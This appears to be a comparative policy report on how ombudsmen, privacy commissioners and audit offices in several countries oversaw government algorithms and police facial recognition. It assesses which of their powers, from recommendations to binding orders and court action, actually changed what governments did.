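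Under the proposals in the ministry's announcement, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police would have to use facial recognition proportionately and on the basis of intelligence that wanted people might be in the area. Independent testers would have to check the software for bias by age, sex and race. The government would write a statutory code of practice in consultation with the new watchdog, and a separate code for shops and other businesses.

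In extreme cases the watchdog could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using the technology. This power goes well beyond the Surveillance Camera Commissioner's power to advise. An injunction is slower than an order from the watchdog itself, but a police chief would find it harder to dispute. The government also promised to make bias testing compulsory, but did not mention any duty to send the results to the watchdog. In December 2025 Webster had urged the Home Office to consider how regulators would learn promptly of research and of any risk of bias. Without such a duty, the Home Office could again keep a test to itself for over a year.

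In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), published on 17 November, Webster welcomed the plan and the compliance powers the new body would have. But he asked which safeguards would be in the statute and which only in the code, how the law would define necessity and proportionality, and whether the new body would have enough money and expertise. The first question, which Ontario's commissioners had asked about Bill 194, matters here because the Home Office would write the code and also buys the database software.

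The government plans to put the rules in a Police Reform Bill, which it had not yet put before Parliament when Webster wrote. Ten days later, the campaign group Privacy International (2026) reported that the Met had begun a six-month trial in which 100 officers can use facial recognition on their phones to identify people on the spot.

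## What the cases show about each power

Britain's planned watchdog could ask a court to stop a police force from using facial recognition. Past uses of such powers can help show whether this would make its warnings effective. The table lists ten disputes from eight jurisdictions, with the time from when an oversight body first raised the problem to when the government, agency or company changed what it was doing, whatever the reason.

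| Case | Bodies that warned | Strongest power used | Time from warning to change | Outcome | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario: law on public-sector AI | Privacy commissioner, human rights commission, later the auditor general | Report to the legislature, based on compulsory access | No AI regulations after three years | Committee rejected the advice in 2024; agencies accepted most of the audit in 2026 | Too early to say |
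| Canada: Clearview AI | Four privacy commissioners | Binding order | A few months, for sales in Canada | Clearview left Canada but kept collecting faces | Courts have upheld two orders; Clearview sought a further appeal |
| Australia: Robodebt | Ombudsman | Recommendation | 31 months | A recipient's lawsuit ended the averaging, and refunds followed | Yes, but software for another scheme later cancelled payments unlawfully |
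| Netherlands: childcare benefits | Ombudsman, data protection authority, human rights institute | Fine | 27 months, for compensation | Compensation, and no more risk scores based on nationality | Mostly, though a new law lets agencies pool data on fraud |
| Finland: automated tax decisions | Deputy-Ombudsman, Chancellor of Justice | Finding of illegality, without an order | Three and a half years | A law that allows such decisions, with safeguards | Yes, so far |
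| Austria: scores for job seekers | Data protection authority | Binding order | A few months | The service deleted the data and never launched the system nationwide | The order failed in court, but the system did not return |
| Italy: live facial recognition | Data protection authority | Prior consultation | None, as the system was not running | Police left it off, and parliament banned such cameras | Yes, but a 2026 decree would allow limited police use |
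| EU: Europol's data | European Data Protection Supervisor | Binding order | Under two years, for some deletions | Legislators let Europol keep much of the rest | No |
| EU: advice on the AI Act | Data protection authorities and the Supervisor | Recommendation | Three years | More bans than the Commission had proposed, fewer than they wanted | The bans did, but legislators delayed other duties |
| Britain: South Wales Police | Information Commissioner, Surveillance Camera Commissioner | Intervention in a court case | About a year, from the 2019 defeat to the 2020 appeal | Judges found the trial unlawful | Forces wrote clearer rules and used the cameras more |

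The overseer is not always responsible for a short time in the fourth column. Clearview left Canada before any commissioner had issued an order, and private citizens brought the lawsuits against Robodebt and South Wales Police.

One case can prove that a power is unnecessary, if a government changed course without it, or insufficient, if a government carried on despite it. Ten cases cannot prove that a power is always needed or always works, so the findings below are firmer on which powers are unnecessary or insufficient than on which are needed or effective.

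### Recommendations

Advice was neither necessary nor sufficient for effective oversight. Austria's data protection authority asked questions and then imposed a ban without first giving advice, while Ontario's legislators and the Dutch benefits office received detailed advice and rejected most of it. In Finland, criticism worked because ministries needed a new law anyway to keep automating.

Outside these cases, governments accept most of what ombudsmen recommend. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Actions Speak* (2024) covers 15 Australian investigations that ended between July 2021 and October 2024, in which agencies accepted 69 of 75 recommendations (92%) in full. Agencies were slower to act on recommendations. Over the same period, the office monitored 153 recommendations and suggestions, some from older investigations, and confirmed that agencies had at least partly carried out 44 (29%).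 The true share could be higher, because the office was still assessing 62% of the 153.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's earlier review, *Did they do what they said they would* (2022), gives a better idea of whether agencies follow through. It checked 73 recommendations that agencies had accepted and found that they had carried out 32 in full, 35 in part and six not at all.

The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, publishes the share of her office's proposals that get a positive reply. Her report *Putting it Right?* (2016) gives a rate of 90% for 2014 and 83% for 2015, when institutions replied positively to 108 of 130 proposals. Her *Annual report 2025* gives 72% for cases closed in 2024. In those cases, institutions accepted 89% of proposed solutions, which suggest a way to settle a case, and 78% of suggestions for improvement. The only other proposals counted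 are formal recommendations, so institutions must have accepted fewer than 72% of those. The harder disputes probably end in a formal recommendation, so the overall rate overstates how often institutions accept proposals in the cases that matter most.

In New South Wales, public bodies accepted 98% of the ombudsman's recommendations they answered in 2024–25, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *NSW Ombudsman Casebook highlights the human impact of public oversight*. In Indonesia, public bodies failed to comply with 60% of recommendations, according to Ispriyarso and Badriyah (2021), in *Improving the Role of Ombudsman as a Monitoring Institution of Public Organization*. Some of the gap arises because the New South Wales figure measures acceptance, while the Indonesian figure measures compliance. SIGMA's *Implementation of ombudsman recommendations (%)* uses a stricter method,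 counting only recommendations that public bodies have fully carried out, and SIGMA's reviewers check a sample of at least five.

All these percentages also give every recommendation the same weight. One inquiry by the European Ombudsman got the Commission to apologise to a contractor for a late payment and pay it with interest. In a compliance rate, that counts as much as persuading a finance ministry to compensate hundreds of families. *The surplus value of the ombudsman* (2005) concluded that Dutch authorities follow ombudsmen's recommendations and that the results are no less effective than those of judges. That may have been right about ordinary complaints, but twelve years later the Dutch benefits office largely refused the ombudsman's childcare recommendations that would cost it money.

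Van Acker and Bouckaert (2019), in *The impact of supreme audit institutions and ombudsmen*, studied why some recommendations succeed, using 14 audits and ombudsman investigations in Belgium and the Netherlands. Parliament, the media, officials' trust in the investigators, and a final meeting to discuss the findings mattered less than in earlier research. Coalition agreements and politicians' wish to save face explained much more. Finland fits this well, since its government's programme had promised more digital services. So does Robodebt, where ministers had publicly defended the scheme for years. The result is slightly discouraging for ombudsmen, who cannot control the timing of coalition agreements.

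### Reports to the legislature

Reporting to legislators is not enough to make a warning effective. Canada's privacy commissioner told Parliament in 2021 that the RCMP had broken the law, and the dispute about what the law required is still open. Ontario's commissioner testified before a legislative committee, which then rejected her main request. Reporting to legislators was not necessary either, since neither the Austrian ban nor the South Wales judgment depended on it.

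A legislature is useful to an overseer mainly when its members have a reason to disagree with ministers. The Sustainable Governance Indicators' *Independent Supervisory Bodies* (2024), which rates the audit offices of 30 countries, gives Austria's the highest mark, but notes that the parliamentary majority decides what to do with the office's reports and sides with the cabinet when in doubt. The office puts pressure on the government mainly through public opinion. By contrast, the Dutch Ombudsman's 2017 report had its greatest effect three years later, once a parliamentary committee could question witnesses under oath.

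Some countries get more out of this power by making it hard for public bodies not to respond. German ministries must follow the federal audit office's advice or give reasons for not doing so. Malta's Ombudsman can take a refusal to the prime minister and then to parliament, and can publish a second report criticising the refusal, according to the European Network of Ombudsmen's *Can a public body refuse to give reasons*. Norway's government has to follow up every report by the auditor general and risks a vote of no confidence if it does not. Norway's Parliamentary Ombud, whom the same parliament appoints, has complained that public bodies take too few of the office's recommendations seriously. The two officers' experiences suggest that advice has more effect when the government has a duty to respond to it than when the overseer only has a right to be heard.

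### Compulsory access

Some overseers needed no special access. Finland's Deputy-Ombudsman objected that no statute allowed software to decide tax cases, and she could establish this from the law and the complaints. The Italian police described their cameras to the Garante, and the Austrian employment service's model was already public.

Access was necessary where the fault lay in files or data that the agency had a motive to hide. The Dutch tax office wrongly denied holding data on second nationalities, and the data protection authority settled the matter by visiting the office and searching the database. Ontario's auditor found in the purchasing agency's records that approved medical software had invented parts of the notes. A written question to the agency would probably not have been enough in either case.

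Robodebt shows that access alone is not enough. The Ombudsman obtained the legal advice against the scheme before he published his report, but he did not pursue whether the scheme was legal.

Australia has since tried to stop officials from using the excuse that they answered only what the Ombudsman asked. The Australian Public Service Commission tells staff to include everything reasonably relevant to a request, even documents that the request does not mention. This would have covered the legal advice that Social Services left out of its first reply in 2017. The Commission also suggests giving the Ombudsman's investigators an agency device so that they can look through the agency's systems. Officials who do not help may face sanctions under the civil service's code of conduct.

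### Notification duties

The Canadian commissioners read about Clearview in the press, and Dutch investigators relied on a tip. British police chiefs knew in September 2024 that their database software was biased, but the Information Commissioner's Office learned of it only 14 months later.

Overseers can therefore find out without a notification duty, but usually late. Whether a duty would be enough is unknown, because none of the disputes involved one covering AI systems or their test results. Britain already had duties to report leaks of personal data, but they did not help.

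Few governments seem likely to volunteer this information. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries and found that fewer than one in five require the government to disclose its own algorithmic systems. More have transparency rules for companies. A legislature that adopts a notification duty would also have to decide what happens to an agency that ignores it. Quebec's rule on biometric databases, which binds public bodies, is one of the few models available.

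### Prior consultation

Italy is the best evidence for this power. The Garante rejected SARI Real Time before the police had switched it on, and the police needed a new law to proceed. The opinion alone kept the system off for more than five years, longer than any binding order in these cases stopped a government that wanted to use its system.

A duty to consult is still not sufficient. The Italian police had to wait only because existing law did not allow the system, and parliament can change that law. The operator of a facial recognition system at a stadium in Rome started using it without asking. In the Europol case, the Supervisor gave his opinion on the bill before legislators added the provisions that overrode his order. A duty to consult has little value if it does not cover later amendments.

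Prior consultation is not strictly necessary either, because Austria's authority issued an order that stopped a system before its nationwide launch. Timing seems to matter more than legal form. The Austrian and Italian authorities both acted before advisers or police officers depended on the software and before it had harmed many people.

### Binding orders

Robodebt, Finland's unregulated tax decisions and the South Wales police trial all ended without a binding order, so an order was not necessary to stop them. Orders were also not always enough, since EU legislators overrode the one against Europol after five months, and British Columbia's did not clearly change anything Clearview was doing.

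The most useful outside research concerns information commissioners, who enforce the public's right to see government records. They do much the same job in many countries, but only some have the power to issue orders. However, an order to hand over a document is much simpler to obey than an order to rebuild a computer system.

*More Power to You?* (Holsen and Pasquier, 2015) compares India and Scotland, where commissioners can issue binding decisions, with Germany and Switzerland, where they can only recommend. It draws on 37 interviews held in 2010 and 2011 with commissioners' staff, officials, people who had appealed, and outside experts. Roughly the same share of appeals ended with the government releasing information in Switzerland as in Scotland, although the Swiss commissioner's only legal power was to see the documents, including confidential ones. He tried to mediate, and wrote a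 recommendation if that failed.

Scotland's commissioner used his stronger power sparingly. In 2010, 37% of the appeals he closed during investigation were settled without a formal decision. He had never taken a public body to court for contempt. Yet he and his head of enforcement thought the power essential, because public bodies had disclosed little under an earlier code of practice with no legal force.

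In India, a study of more than 7,500 decisions by the central commission found that public bodies had complied with only 20% to 30% of those requiring full disclosure, although these decisions were binding. The commission could fine the responsible official but could not collect an unpaid fine, and by one count it imposed penalties in 0.3% of its cases between 2005 and August 2008. RTI Rating, which scores access-to-information laws, still gives India full marks for binding decisions because the score depends on the wording of the statute.

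Four countries are too few to separate the effect of the powers from other differences between the countries. Swiss officials may be more willing to release documents than Scottish ones, or Swiss requesters may bring stronger appeals. An earlier study, *Insight on Oversight* (Holsen and Pasquier, 2012), found that scarce resources, weak leadership and a culture of secrecy inside the public bodies hampered the law in all four countries.

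Canada allows a comparison within one country because its federal Information Commissioner could only make recommendations until 2019, when it gained the power to issue orders. A witness told members of parliament, in a transcript on openparliament.ca, that an earlier commissioner reported compliance above 95% and that order powers would damage the relationship with agencies. The Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada disagreed after more than 10,000 investigations. Its *Strengthening oversight* (2015) argues, among other points, that an order would put the burden of going to court on the institution instead of the person seeking the records.

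According to the Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada (2026), the commissioner had issued 1,143 orders by February 2026, and 12 institutions had challenged 69 of them, about 6%, in the Federal Court. On average, fewer than 5% of investigated complaints ended with an order. Nearly nine in ten orders concerned delays and required the institution only to give an overdue answer. Caroline Maynard, the commissioner, told a House of Commons committee that the power to issue orders had significantly improved the system and that she used it only when other efforts failed.

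This supports Cofone's argument that a commissioner who can give orders seldom has to, but orders rose from two in 2020–21 to 375 in 2024–25. World Press Freedom Canada's *Transparency trouble at Carney's Privy Council Office* reports that orders against the Privy Council Office, the prime minister's department, rose from 25 to 42 to 63 over three years. The office would presumably have needed fewer orders if it had expected to obey them.

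Some institutions neither carried out an order nor challenged it in court, according to a passage from Commissioner Maynard's annual report that a member of parliament quoted in a committee hearing (openparliament.ca). The commissioner then has to ask a judge for a writ of mandamus, a court order requiring a public body to do its legal duty. The office's figures list nine such cases. Even a binding order against a government may therefore need a second proceeding to enforce it. An order is still stronger than a recommendation, because a department that ignores an order is openly breaking the law.

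### Court action

None of the oversight bodies in these cases won a final judgment against its own government or agency. The European Data Protection Supervisor and the Austrian authority lost, and Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission supported a claim that failed. Individuals did better. A welfare recipient's case ended Robodebt's averaging, Dutch parents won concessions in court before the Ombudsman reported, and Edward Bridges won his case against South Wales Police, in which two commissioners intervened.

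Finland and Italy did not need court action because their governments accepted that they needed a law. Elsewhere, once a ministry disputed what the law meant, only a court or a legislature could settle the question. A recommendation can leave such a dispute unresolved. According to the OECD, nobody can appeal the decisions of Japan's oversight commission because they are not binding. In France, a person denied government records can challenge the agency's refusal in court, but not the oversight commission's opinion. The RCMP's dispute with Canada's privacy commissioner remains unresolved for much the same reason.

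Judges can also make an overseer's job harder. Dutch administrative courts upheld the all-or-nothing rule on childcare benefits for years, which made the ministry's position look sound. Winning in court is not sufficient either, since more British police forces took up live facial recognition after Bridges won.

An overseer's standing to sue matters most when the other routes fail. The Supervisor needed it because legislators had cancelled his order and no private person was well placed to complain. In a case like Robodebt, money and legal help for the people affected would probably have been quicker than giving the Ombudsman a right to sue.

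### Did agreement between overseers add force?

In both Ontario and the Dutch dispute over the law on income-related benefits, three bodies gave much the same warning and the government did not act on it. Their agreement did not make up for their lack of power.

The Canadian finding on Clearview carried four signatures, but the company went to court only because three of the signatories could issue orders.

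Finland only appears to be an exception, because parliament's Constitutional Law Committee could effectively block a bill. The Deputy-Ombudsman and the Chancellor of Justice agreed with the committee, but ministries would have faced the same obstacle if the two officials had said nothing.

Overseers helped one another more by passing on evidence than by repeating the same warning. The Dutch data protection authority, for example, built its case on documents from an inquiry that the Ombudsman had abandoned. Joint statements take less work to produce, but politicians find them easier to ignore.

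Agreement between separate offices working from different laws helps because a minister can no longer attribute the problem to one difficult commissioner. The joint opinion on the AI Act may have helped persuade the European Parliament to vote for a full ban on live facial recognition, though it probably had the most influence on legislators who already had doubts.

### Staff, money and independence

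Legal powers are of little use to an office without the staff to exercise them. Audit offices are comparatively large. According to the Sustainable Governance Indicators, Germany's has about 1,050 staff and a budget of €187 million, Norway's has 450 staff, Austria's and Denmark's have about 300 each, and Finland's has about 150. All five earn the top mark for effectiveness, so size alone does not explain the score. The Danish auditors found that seven of 12 critical government IT systems were not secure enough, and the government proposed more money to fix them. An office with those skills could also test a benefits algorithm.

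More people are also asking for help. The European Ombudsman received 54% more complaints in 2025 than in 2024, partly because people learned about the office from AI tools. Some of the tools' advice was wrong, and the number of complaints the office had to reject as ineligible rose by 86%. Sorting them takes staff away from investigations. Other ombudsmen can probably expect a similar increase, and their budgets were set before it began.

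A government can weaken an office without changing its legal powers. In Ireland, the law guarantees the information commissioner's independence, but a minister decides whether the office gets more resources, which RTI Rating describes as a long-standing problem. Croatia's parliament votes the budget for its commissioner, and the amount is too small for the office to apply the law in full. Kenya's statute required parliament to review, after five years, the mandate of the commission that now enforces access to information, with a view to merging it with the human rights commission.

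Fixed terms protect the head of an oversight office. Austria's parliament elects the head of the audit office for 12 years and cannot re-elect them, so they have no reason to seek its favor for a second term. In Germany, only a judicial decision can remove the head of the audit office. But an office also needs a way to remove a bad leader. Finland's parliament dismissed its auditor general in 2021 during a scandal, without consulting the judiciary, and a court later convicted the former auditor general. The dismissal was justified, but the same procedure would be dangerous if a resentful majority used it.

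Changes to an office's jurisdiction are harder to guard against. Ontario's Bill 97 changed the jurisdiction of the province's privacy commissioner, and the federal plan for a new digital regulator would change that of Canada's privacy commissioner. Neither measure affects the safeguards people usually check when judging whether an office is independent.

Independent oversight of AI is still uncommon. Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, writes in his foreword to the 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI that 28 of the 135 countries have built independent oversight bodies. Some 126 governments have committed to responsible AI. The data cover November 2023 to September 2025. More than 140 states have an ombudsman, so the 28 must refer to something narrower than general oversight. The count is best read as a measure of how few governments have given an independent body a clear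 mandate for AI. It leaves out the older offices that did most of the oversight in the disputes above.

The same index found evidence of implementation for only 55% of active AI frameworks, and for 45% in the Global South. Money and technical capacity explain part of this difference. Dhar argues that bargaining power explains another part, because many countries regulate technology that they depend on and cannot replace.

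### What ten disputes cannot show

Most of these disputes became known because something went wrong, so they make oversight look weaker than it usually is. Robodebt and the Dutch benefits affair were among the worst administrative scandals of their time, and journalists, lawyers and parliaments kept returning to them. In July 2023 the European Commission (2023) was still asking the Netherlands to continue its follow-up to the benefits affair.

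Successful oversight leaves much less of a trace. In 2020 Australia's Ombudsman reported on a single complaint from a man in detention, Mr C, about access to disability support. The disability agency accepted and carried out all five recommendations. Few people outside the field will have heard of the case. The same must be true of AI systems that ministries quietly dropped after a privacy commissioner questioned their use, and there is no record of how many there were.

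A high acceptance rate may simply mean that an office asks for little. The Commonwealth Ombudsman says it designs its recommendations to be reasonable and targeted, and that agencies are unlikely to accept unrealistic ones. This is sensible, but an office that drops its hardest request before publishing will also raise its acceptance rate. The 2017 Robodebt report left out the question of legality, and the department accepted everything in it.

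Compliance may be a cause of strong powers as well as a result of them. Legislators might grant order powers most readily where ministries already obey their overseers, since the powers would change little there. The offices would then appear effective because of their powers, when the real cause was the ministries' willingness to comply. Denmark's ombudsman has no order power, but its criticism normally changes what the authorities do. If it could issue binding orders, it might get the same results, and observers might wrongly attribute them to the orders.

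Legislators can also have the reverse motive. Canada gave its Information Commissioner order powers after years of complaints about secrecy, so a simple comparison with a more open country would make the powers look harmful. The federal figures avoid some of this problem because they cover the same institutions before and after 2019. But they count orders and lawsuits, not how much information people received, and complaints about late answers are easier to resolve than disputes over how a machine-learning model affects benefit claimants.
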